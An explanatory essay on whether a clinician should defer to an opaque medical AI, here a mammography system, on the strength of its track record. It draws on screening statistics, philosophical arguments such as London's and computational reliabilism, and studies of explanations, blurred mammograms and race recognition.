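# Should a clinician defer to a medical AI system because it has long been right, without knowing how it works?

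## What exactly is the question?

Medical AI systems take in a patient's data, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing, and return a finding, a risk score or a recommendation. Many are trained on large collections of past cases, and often even their developers cannot explain how a system reached a particular answer. A clinician who works with such a system can still see how often it has been right. The question is whether that record gives her enough reason to follow the system when she disagrees with it. This is a question for medicine and also for social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. Philosophers have written much more about when a layperson should take an expert's word than about when an expert should rely on a machine.

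### A disagreement over one mammogram

A radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year. These are breast X-rays, mostly of women without symptoms, and about 5 in 1,000 show cancer, or about 25 of the 5,000. An AI system reads the same images, and for years its answers have turned out right. This morning it marks a mammogram for recall, meaning the woman should come back for more tests, but it gives no reasons. The radiologist has already looked at the image and found nothing, and when she looks again she still finds nothing.

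The numbers are ordinary. In guidance updated in March 2024, the NHS Breast Screening Programme asks every reader in England to report at least 5,000 cases a year, at least 4,000 of them from screening. The American minimum is 480, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, a study of English readers. *Digital Breast Tomosynthesis May Improve Breast Cancer Screening Performance in Community Settings*, in The ASCO Post, gives the American detection rate as 5.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

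In England two people read every mammogram, and when they disagree the service can pass the images to a third reader or a small panel. Our case leaves out these other readers so that the radiologist has only the machine's record and her own reading to go on. Under the English programme, a reader who arbitrates alone should report at least 5,000 cases a year and ideally have two years' experience in breast screening. The programme also compares every reader's detection and recall rates with national averages each year. Human readers, too, therefore earn their standing partly through a record, but a radiologist can ask a colleague what he saw, which she cannot do with the machine.

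### What counts as deferring

To defer here means to adopt the system's answer because it is the system's answer, even when one's own judgement differs. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the term "epistemic authority" for a source that is in a substantially better position than oneself to know about some field. He asks how much special weight to give such a source once one has recognised it, and treats how to recognise it as a separate question. The two questions are hard to separate in the radiologist's case, because she has little besides the system's record by which to recognise it as an authority.

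Much everyday use of AI involves no deference. Suppose the system draws a box around one spot on a scan, and when the clinician looks there, she sees a faint distortion she had missed. She changes her mind because of what she sees, and the box only showed her where to look. She would be deferring if she still saw nothing there but accepted the system's finding anyway.

Trust also differs from deference, because trust is a standing attitude toward a system, whereas a clinician defers, or declines to defer, on a particular answer. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) draws on an account by Simpson in which trust grows out of relying on other people's cooperation. Things cannot cooperate, so we can have only "predictive trust" in them, an expectation that they will prove reliable. The radiologist may have strong predictive trust in the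 machine and still overrule one of its answers. She may also distrust it and follow its answer because her hospital's rules tell her to.

Deferring to an AI is also different from letting it act alone, though the MASAI trial in Sweden shows how the boundary can blur. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the system's risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram, and the system also marked suspicious findings for them. The system therefore determined how much human attention each woman's images got, but it did not replace the human reader. A radiologist who defers still makes the decision and could have decided otherwise.

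Mammography is a fairly favorable case for deference. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions for it. He thinks the ones that come close are narrow medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation, work in a well-defined domain and let clinicians question odd results.

### Why nobody can look inside

People can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box, or opaque, system but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, traces opacity to three sources: companies or states keep the workings secret, most people lack the technical training to understand them, and machine learning at scale produces something too complex to follow. Zhang and Zhang apply this division to medicine. They add that better regulation can reduce the secrecy and better education can reduce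 the ignorance, but the complexity comes with machine learning itself.

The system is too complex for the radiologist to understand, even if she had the company's code and a second degree in computer science. She would still have a very long list of numbers that training had adjusted, with no account of why this mammogram came out as "recall". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between "training opacity", where experts cannot say how the system's internal numbers arose from its training data, and "inference opacity", where they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Training opacity might trouble a regulator more, but inference opacity matters more to a radiologist reading one patient's images.

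*When is AI “just another innovation”?* points out that established medical practices also vary in how well anyone understands their mechanisms, particularly complex interventions that work in several ways at once. But these practices usually come with trials, guidelines and a stated rationale that a doctor can examine. A deep-learning system may perform strongly overall even if no one can explain it in a way that makes clinical sense.

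### What "right for years" could mean

Suppose the AI in the case performs about as well as the AI-supported arm of MASAI. That is a loan, since the Swedish figures describe radiologists working with AI and not the machine by itself, but it gives realistic numbers. Over the radiologist's year the AI's answers would then look roughly like this:

| | AI says recall | AI says clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
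| Cancer | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| No cancer | 75 | 4,900 | 4,975 |
| Total | 95 | 4,905 | 5,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 4,920 out of 5,000, or 98.4%. This high figure means very little, because a machine that cleared every woman without analyzing any images would be right 4,975 times, an accuracy of 99.5%, and would miss all 25 cancers.

Screening programmes therefore use two other measures. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the system flags, here 20 of 25, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears, here 4,900 of 4,975, or 98.5%. In the trial by Gommers and colleagues, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

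A system that flags more readily finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, and one that flags less readily does the reverse. *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*, from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, an American research network, reports that from 2007 to 2013 American radiologists flagged 6,367 of 7,323 cancers (86.9%) and cleared 1,451,753 of 1,633,101 women without cancer (88.9%). At those rates, the radiologist's year would bring about 22 found cancers and some 550 false alarms, compared with 20 and 75 in the table. The two sets of figures come from different countries and periods, so comparing them does not establish who is better. But the difference in balance shows that "more often right" has no single meaning until someone decides how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found.

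A system that gives probabilities can also be judged on its calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match what happens. Suppose an AI gave each of 20 mammograms an 80% chance of showing cancer. If it is well calibrated, about 16 of them should be cancers. If only 8 are, the system may still be good at ranking suspicious images above harmless ones, but a radiologist who took the 80% at face value would think cancer twice as likely as it was.

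In the table, the AI is right 98.4% of the time, but only 20 of the 95 women it flags, about one in five, have cancer. That figure covers all its flags, including the many obvious ones she would agree with. She can't tell from the overall record whether the AI does much worse on mammograms where she has looked twice and found nothing, or whether it is especially useful there.

### Who decides what was right

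All these measures compare the system's answer with a reference standard, the test or follow-up that people accept as a stand-in for the truth. For a woman who comes back for tests, the standard can be a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue. Women whom screening clears don't get biopsies, so for them the standard is follow-up over time. Gommers and colleagues count "interval cancers", which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last scheduled one. A record of this kind is always somewhat out of date, because it may take two years to find out whether the system was right about a mammogram.

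Other standards are quicker but weaker. *Diagnostic performance of tomosynthesis plus synthetic mammography versus full‐field digital mammography*, a review of screening studies, found that all but one of its sensitivity figures came from readers re-examining old images. The exception, a trial in Oslo, also counted cancers that caused symptoms in the two years after screening, so "sensitivity" means somewhat different things in different studies. Zhang and Zhang describe a harder case in lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan. Biopsy is the gold standard, but not every patient has one, so experienced doctors label the scans by eye, and their labels vary with their equipment, judgement and hospital's conventions.

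If doctors' opinions are the reference standard, an AI's record measures how often it agreed with doctors, and anything it correctly finds that they missed counts as an error. Such a record could never show that the AI should overrule a radiologist when the two disagree. For the rest of the case, "right for years" therefore means right as judged by biopsy and follow-up.

### Four questions in one

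"Should she defer?" now comes apart into questions that could have different answers.

One question is whether a track record can justify belief when nobody knows how the system produces its answers. Lange sets out the usual argument that it can: if a source reliably does better than you do, deferring to it gives you the best chance of being right, and mixing in your own opinion risks making things worse. Even people who accept the record as good evidence disagree about whether the system's answer should replace the clinician's own reasons, be weighed alongside them, or prompt her to seek another opinion.

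She would need a long record, partly because there are few cancers among her cases. With 25 cancers a year, one found or missed moves the measured sensitivity by four percentage points. The advantage of AI support in MASAI, 6.7 points, would amount to fewer than two extra cancers in her year. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* describes the same difficulty with human readers, whose individual figures are imprecise when their caseloads are small because cancer is rare in screening.

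Even a long and excellent record covers only past patients, and the clinician has to decide about the next one. Zhang and Zhang note that much medical AI is trained on data from leading hospitals and often goes wrong in community clinics. Performance can also vary within a single programme. In MASAI, sensitivity improved across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

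Finally, what she is justified in believing does not settle what she should do. Suppose she concludes from the AI's flag and her own two looks that the chance of cancer is one in ten. She may still be right to recall the woman, even though the woman probably does not have cancer, because more tests would do far less harm than a missed tumour. She also has duties beyond getting the answer right. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* observes that people expect medical professionals to be able to explain the reasoning behind a diagnosis, at least after the fact. "The system flagged it" gives them little reasoning, though it may turn out to be the best available.

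### What clinicians say they want

Zhang and Zhang report that doctors are even more reluctant than patients to rely on things they cannot explain. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). The interviews took place between December 2023 and April 2024 and included cardiologists, emergency doctors, anaesthetists, critical care doctors, GPs and junior doctors. But most of these clinicians said they did not particularly need to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One emergency doctor, already overwhelmed, wanted to know less. Another interviewee compared the software's opacity to the "instinct and gut" of an experienced reader.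 A few did want explanations, to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients, and many liked pictures showing which part of the tracing the software had used.

The same people had little faith in the ECG software they already use. Several had learned early in their careers to ignore its readings. A junior doctor described a machine that reported a STEMI, a serious kind of heart attack, on a tracing where the doctor could not see one: "I was terrified." This doctor was in the radiologist's situation, except that the machine had a bad record. The interviewees complained mostly about wrong answers and missing clinical context. At least one pointed out that the current software is a black box too, so opacity alone can hardly explain why they distrust it and look forward to its successors.

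The interviewees were 23 volunteers found through mailing lists and word of mouth, so they cannot be taken to represent the profession, and people do not always act as they say they will. The researchers were developing an explainable algorithm, which if anything makes their finding of lukewarm demand for explanations more believable. The larger difficulty is that these clinicians would accept an unexplained answer from a system whose accuracy was "guaranteed", while the radiologist has only a record. She must work out how far that record amounts to a guarantee for the woman whose mammogram she is reading. The interviewees were clearer about responsibility. They said patients want to know that a clinician, not a computer, answers for the outcome.

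## Can a track record alone justify believing a system nobody understands?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for trusting a well-tested system without an explanation of how it works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus or movement towards one. The papers repeatedly discussed London and his opponent Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the four standard principles of medical ethics.

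### Aspirin, lithium and the case for accuracy

London begins with structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will stand by describing its materials and calculating how it will behave under load. They can do this only because they know nearly all the causes that matter. People expect the same kind of explanation from doctors, who often lack that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and the reason it works remains uncertain.

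London also argues that theories about causes have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. These people got lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Both treatments were based on plausible theories, and doctors discovered the mistakes only by measuring what happened to patients.

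London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing should count for more than explanation. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because its staff can follow the reasoning, it will miss disease in some patients and give others tests they don't need. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for this harm. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy may be just as lethal.

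London's argument is strong against a ban on opaque systems, but it supports the radiologist less than she might hope, because several years of correct answers in one clinic fall well short of the validation he asks for. He wants developers to test a system on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real practice. He also wants researchers to compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and measure results that matter to them. Hospitals should then keep auditing the system and use it only for the tasks it has passed.

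The argument is also about which system to choose. A hospital could accept it, buy the most accurate product, and still have no advice for a radiologist who disagrees with its reading of one mammogram.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who say that results from drug trials carry over to ordinary clinics better than results from AI trials do. A machine-learning system that works well at one hospital can do badly at another in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

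Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere. An AI system can also be the same everywhere if its makers don't change it, but the images it works on depend on lamps, scanners and technicians' habits as well as on the patient. When makers release an update, the updated system is a bit like a new drug under an old name, and the earlier version's record may not apply to it.

Blackman and Veerapen do not think this makes explanations necessary. If the developers disclose who was in the training data, a clinician can compare her patient with those people, much as she would with the participants in a drug trial. They add that a system can give a rational-looking explanation and still be wrong. Both points seem right. But even if the radiologist confirms that the training data included women of her patient's age, she can't check whether it included enough images with whatever feature produced this answer,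 because nobody knows what that feature was.

Another critic calls the lithium comparison "inapt" in a review. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows what she considered when she decided to prescribe it. If her patient were very unlike the people in the trials, she could decide against it. With an opaque system, she knows neither how it works nor what went into the decision.

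A doctor who prescribes lithium uses evidence about many patients to reach her own judgement about one, whereas the mammography system gives the radiologist a conclusion about one woman. This difference matters most when the radiologist and the system disagree. A laboratory test that works in a poorly understood way would be a closer comparison than a drug. Doctors do act on surprising test results, though they usually weigh them with everything else they know about the patient. Whether a system's answer should replace those other reasons is a separate dispute.

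### Computational reliabilism

London says which kind of evidence to prefer, but he gives no general account of when a clinician is justified in believing an opaque system's answer. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to provide one. They build on reliabilism, the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how it works. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. Durán and Formanek had already developed a version for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Jongsma apply to medical AI.

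Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable system produced it, where a reliable system is one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process got the earlier results right by luck)

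Hardly anyone would deny this. Ten correct answers from a sound system are a reason to expect an eleventh, and ten lucky guesses are not. But the ten answers look the same either way. A long record makes pure luck implausible, yet a system could also have been right for years because of something that was true only of the patients it had met so far. The clinician needs some way to tell, and this is the job of what Durán and Jongsma call reliability indicators. They take over four from the earlier work:

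- Verification and validation. In verification, developers compare a program's results with solutions they already know. In validation, they compare them with experimental data. For the mammography system, validation would mean scoring its answers against biopsy and follow-up.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is only an artefact of how someone built it. A developer might brighten a mammogram slightly, for instance, and check that the answer stays the same.
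- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. This draws on how people have designed, coded and run algorithms, so it is broader than one system's score, and the failures count too.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgements and evaluations of specialists.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because medicine depends heavily on it and because a system can be more reliable in one institution than in another. They mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

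Years of correct results count as part of a system's history of implementations, and they also provide some validation. But the radiologist can't learn from them whether the system is robust, or whether any specialist has examined how it was built and tested. So even under a theory meant to justify trust in opaque systems, a good record is only part of what she needs.

The mammography system is right about nearly every woman, but most of the women it flags don't have cancer. If the radiologist assumed a flag was probably correct because the system is usually right, she would be wrong about most of those women. The track record justifies only the weaker belief that a flag raises a woman's chance of cancer from one in 200 to about one in five. That would be ample reason to take a flag seriously, even though nobody understands how the system works, if the radiologist had not yet looked at the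 mammogram. But she has looked at it, and the one-in-five figure doesn't take into account what she saw.

### What the critics got in reply

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a set of commentaries on the article. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that some commentators took computational reliabilism for a fixed recipe. They reply that their list of indicators is open to additions, that they have not ranked the indicators, and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. One commentator, Grote, had discussed measures of how uncertain a system's answer is. Durán and Jongsma readily accept these as another indicator, but not one that would be enough by itself.

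Although this makes the theory easier to defend, it also makes it harder to use. Suppose one hospital has ten years of good results for a system but no robustness tests, while another has excellent robustness tests but only six months of results. Durán and Jongsma don't rank these kinds of evidence or set a minimum for either, so they can't say which hospital has the better reason to trust its system, or whether either has enough.

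Their position on transparency is also unclear. They argue that explaining an opaque algorithm leads to a regress. To show how algorithm A works, someone needs a further procedure P that displays the relevant variables and steps. But P may have left out something important, and checking that would require an explanation of P, and so on. They therefore present computational reliabilism as a view that needs no transparency. Later in the same article, however, they propose transparency as an extra indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. If it were necessary, no fully opaque system could be shown to be reliable. They probably mean the much weaker claim that some insight into a system can add to the case for it.

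The regress argument also proves less than its proponents suggest. Researchers can test whether P works without seeing inside it. If P indicates that the answer depended on a bright spot in the upper left of the image, a researcher can remove the spot and see whether the answer changes. Enough of these tests would give P a track record of its own, which a reliabilist ought to accept.

Durán and Jongsma agree with their critics that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. They imagine a system that warns of a high risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may fully believe the warning, and both would say they were putting safety first.

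### Human experts are opaque too

Defenders of opaque systems can answer that doctors can't see inside one another's heads either. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and his co-authors, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. London similarly thinks clinical judgement relies on associations in the clinician's brain that other people often cannot inspect. Defenders can therefore argue that if the radiologist would accept a colleague's opinion because the colleague is usually right, the radiologist should accept the machine's for the same reason.

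Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a powerful argument against giving up opaque systems altogether, but they say it is compatible with preferring systems that people can interpret.

However, a human colleague can give the radiologist a reason that she can check. Suppose he tells her that he would recall the woman because of a slight distortion near the chest wall. Even if he is wrong about what first caught his attention, she now knows to look there. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish between explaining a judgement, which means describing how someone arrived at it, and justifying it, which means showing why it is a good one. A system that displays only the word "recall" does neither, whereas the colleague may have explained himself badly and still given her a justification that she can check.

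If the colleague can only say that something looks wrong to him, he is much more like the AI system. The clinician might still recall the woman on his word, and she would then be relying on his record.

### What could an explanation add?

Understanding how a system works could reveal a problem that its track record doesn't show. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who could go home would have taken that care away from people who needed it. The researchers preferred less accurate models whose weights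 they could read and correct.

London responds that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had validated it for. This is fair, but someone first has to notice that the decision differs from the prediction. Comparing the network's predictions with the actual deaths would not have revealed the problem, but anyone who could read the weight on asthma would have had a reason to question using the network for that decision.

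Caruana's team wanted an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short set of rules. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, in which developers keep the opaque model and use a second method to give some account of its output. Examples include a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, or a similar case from the past.

London's argument assumes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, particularly for data with naturally meaningful features, as is common in medicine. Hatherley and colleagues report that she and a co-author also point to image recognition studies in which researchers built in some interpretability without losing much accuracy. Rudin would allow an opaque system in high-stakes decisions only after someone had shown that no interpretable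 one did as well. If she is right about mammograms, hospitals can have both accuracy and understanding, and the case for accepting opaque systems would be much weaker, since it depends on their being more accurate.

Hatherley and colleagues think clinicians may have good reason to prefer interpretable systems even if there is a real trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. A more accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors still have to interpret and use its answers. People sometimes keep rejecting an algorithm after watching it do well, and this is more common when they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. A slightly less accurate system that doctors actually use could therefore help more patients. This argument is useful to designers, but less so to the radiologist deciding whether she ought to follow the machine, because the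 fact that experts like her often don't follow it doesn't settle whether she should.

After-the-fact explanations are meant to avoid the trade-off, since they leave the accurate model unchanged. Hatherley and colleagues are sceptical, citing among others the 2021 *Science* article "Beware explanations from AI in health care" by Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen. Such an explanation only approximates what the model computes, and it may be unclear how closely. A clinician may therefore mistake a neat account for how the system actually reached its answer, and trust that answer more than she should.

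Hatherley and colleagues describe a case similar to the radiologist's, in which an explanation method highlights the features of a breast scan that contributed most to a "high risk" result. They say that even if the features look relevant, this gives a physician little reason to accept the result, especially if she disagrees with it. At most, the radiologist learns which part of the image she and the system disagree about.

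### Do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an experiment using photographs of skin. With written explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. These figures do not cover clinicians.

Each of the 623 participants judged whether 12 images showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone judged every image both with and without the AI's help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help and varied whether the AI's answer came before or after the person's own. A language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. The table gives the change in accuracy with the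 AI's help, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are in points, since ten gains of 13.4 and two losses of 21.1 average to a gain of about 7.7 per image.

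Much of the effect came from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. Compared with the answer alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when the AI was wrong. By these numbers, written explanations improve accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The extra loss when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not, so this threshold is a rough guide at best.

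These participants do not seem to have used the explanations to tell good answers from bad ones. They followed the AI more, which improved their scores because it was right more often than they were. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts even found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The scores are also a problem for critics of deference, because participants averaged 69.7% without help and 75.8% with it, but would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI every time.

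Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options. The photographs covered 34 conditions. Without help, the doctors' first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 points. The gain was largest when the AI gave only its answer and smallest when it added a written explanation, though the difference could be chance. Wrong suggestions barely reduced the doctors' accuracy. Xu attributes this to experts' ability to check what they read against what they already know. Xu gave this explanation in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which marked the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

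He may be right, since medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did. But the doctors got only 11.5% right by themselves, so they had little accuracy to lose. They also passed up many correct suggestions. The AI was right about four times in five, but their first answer with its help was right only about a third of the time. It would be a mistake to call all of this resilience, because sticking with one's own answer protects a doctor when the AI is wrong but also leads her to reject correct suggestions.

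The written explanations did help the doctors match their confidence to their accuracy, which matters when they disagree with the AI. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any AI. In the group with written explanations, the share of doctors who got an answer right only when the AI did was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first.

Other studies of clinicians are less reassuring. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though they contained errors. A study of physicians who used a language model reached the conclusion in its title, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but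 lead to false reliance* (2026).

The best results for explanations come from systems that explain their diagnoses the way dermatologists do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted such a system more than a conventional one and felt surer of their diagnoses. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, so the later finding that such a system improved diagnostic accuracy is more important (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). These explanations may help because, like the colleague's remark about the chest wall, they direct a doctor to something she can check for herself. They could not do that if the system had detected something no doctor can see.

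## What does the machine see that the clinician cannot, and the reverse?

A radiologist and an AI system can rely on different information in the same mammogram. Researchers can test this by removing one kind of information from the images and seeing whose answers change. If blurring the fine detail makes the system less accurate but not the radiologists, the system was using detail that the radiologists were not.

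### Blurring the mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared ten radiologists with neural networks on 720 screening exams from New York University. Neural networks are the kind of trained model behind most software that reads images.

Any image can be broken down into patterns of light and dark at different scales. The broad patterns carry the overall shape of the breast, and the fine ones carry sharp edges and tiny specks. The researchers made this breakdown with a standard mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, then weakened the fine patterns and put the image back together. The weakening followed a formula:

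M = exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

Here D is how fine a pattern is, and M is the share of its strength that remains after blurring. The cutoff D₀ sets how strong the blur is. A pattern exactly at the cutoff keeps about 61% of its strength, one twice as fine keeps about 14%, and the broadest patterns keep nearly all of theirs. The researchers used eight levels of blur as well as the untouched images.

Each radiologist read each exam once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, so no one could remember a clearer version. Five networks read every exam at every level. A statistical model estimated how the radiologists would have read the exams at the other levels and separated the effect of the blur from the habits of individual readers. The researchers then compared each group with its own performance on clear images, rather than testing which group was better overall.

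Whether blur affected radiologists and networks differently depended on the kind of abnormality. Blur made both worse at picking out malignant microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that show up as white specks, so the researchers could not conclude that the two use different features. For soft tissue lesions (masses, lopsided densities and places where the tissue looks pulled out of shape), blur had almost no effect on the radiologists, but the networks became less confident and worse at telling malignant cases from the rest. If the researchers had pooled the two kinds of abnormality, they would have concluded that radiologists and networks respond to blur in much the same way.

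Seven radiologists also marked the areas they found most suspicious in 120 of the exams. The researchers blurred only those areas, only the rest of the image, or everything. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the rest of the image reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring everything. Much of the detail the networks relied on was therefore outside the areas the radiologists had marked.

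The radiologists could see that detail was missing, but they didn't rely on that detail. Earlier work suggests that radiologists notice blur from about 0.4 mm, and the result holds at levels above that, so it doesn't mean that the networks could detect finer detail than the radiologists. The networks could do without the detail too. New networks trained on blurred images did about as well on soft tissue lesions as networks trained and tested on clear images.

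The exams included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. These were also research networks, so a hospital's current product may use different features. But the finding held for a second network design, and it shows that a network can read mammograms competently while relying on features radiologists ignore.

### Race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a signal that radiologists do not know how to see. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from the group in question than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

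The researchers then tested whether the networks were picking up something ordinary, such as body size or diseases that are more common in one group. A model given only the patients' body-mass index scored 0.55, and one given only their diagnoses scored at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and build together gave about 0.65. For mammograms, breast density and age gave 0.61. Bone density differs on average between Black and white Americans, but when the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove that information, networks still scored about 0.95 for Black patients.

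The signal was also very hard to remove. Networks usually did nearly as well with one ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole, and they did better than chance on images shrunk to four pixels by four. They also did well on images with the broad patterns filtered out (Makino's team had filtered out the fine detail), even when the radiologists on the project could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

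Radiologists widely believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues rely on that belief and report no test of it, so the evidence that radiologists cannot do this is weaker than the evidence that the networks can. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

A network trained to detect disease can encode information about race without being trained to do so. In *Reading Race*, a preprint of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took such a network and froze everything except its final layer. They then trained a new final layer to predict race from what the rest of the network had already extracted, and it reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026)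 points out that a model's ability to learn race does not show that its diagnoses depend on it.

Some hidden signals are medically useful. Gichoya and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models predicted high blood pressure and whether the patient smoked from photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. An eye doctor would not expect to see from such a photograph that someone smokes. But she can check the predictions by asking the patient about smoking and having a nurse measure the blood pressure, even if she doesn't know what the model detected in the photograph.

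### What is it worth to look and see nothing?

Whether the radiologist's failure to find anything counts against the system's flag depends on what the system was using, as some made-up numbers show.

About 21% of the women the system flags have cancer. If the system relies on much the same signs as the clinician does, she might see no sign of cancer in two out of ten flagged women who have it and eight out of ten who don't. When she sees no sign, the chance of cancer would then fall to about 6%. But if the system relies on signs she can't see, she might see no sign of cancer in nine out of ten flagged women, whether or not they have it. Her seeing no sign would then leave the chance at about 21%.

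In the second case, her failure to find anything is not evidence that the system is wrong or that it is right, because she would see nothing either way. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used its knowledge of race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the same images.

The radiologist doesn't know which case she is in. Makino's results suggest that the answer may vary with the abnormality, and that she could be less able to check a flag for a soft tissue lesion by eye than she would assume. Still, most real cases probably fall between the two extremes, because a system that uses some hidden features may also use many that she knows.

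Other people with access to the system's record can check it by breaking it down by race, sex and age, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend. The result can depend on which measure they use. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. None differed significantly by race in sensitivity or in AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks patients with disease above patients without it. But the false-alarm rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Across both hospitals combined, the typical gap was about nine percentage points, compared with three or four expected by chance.

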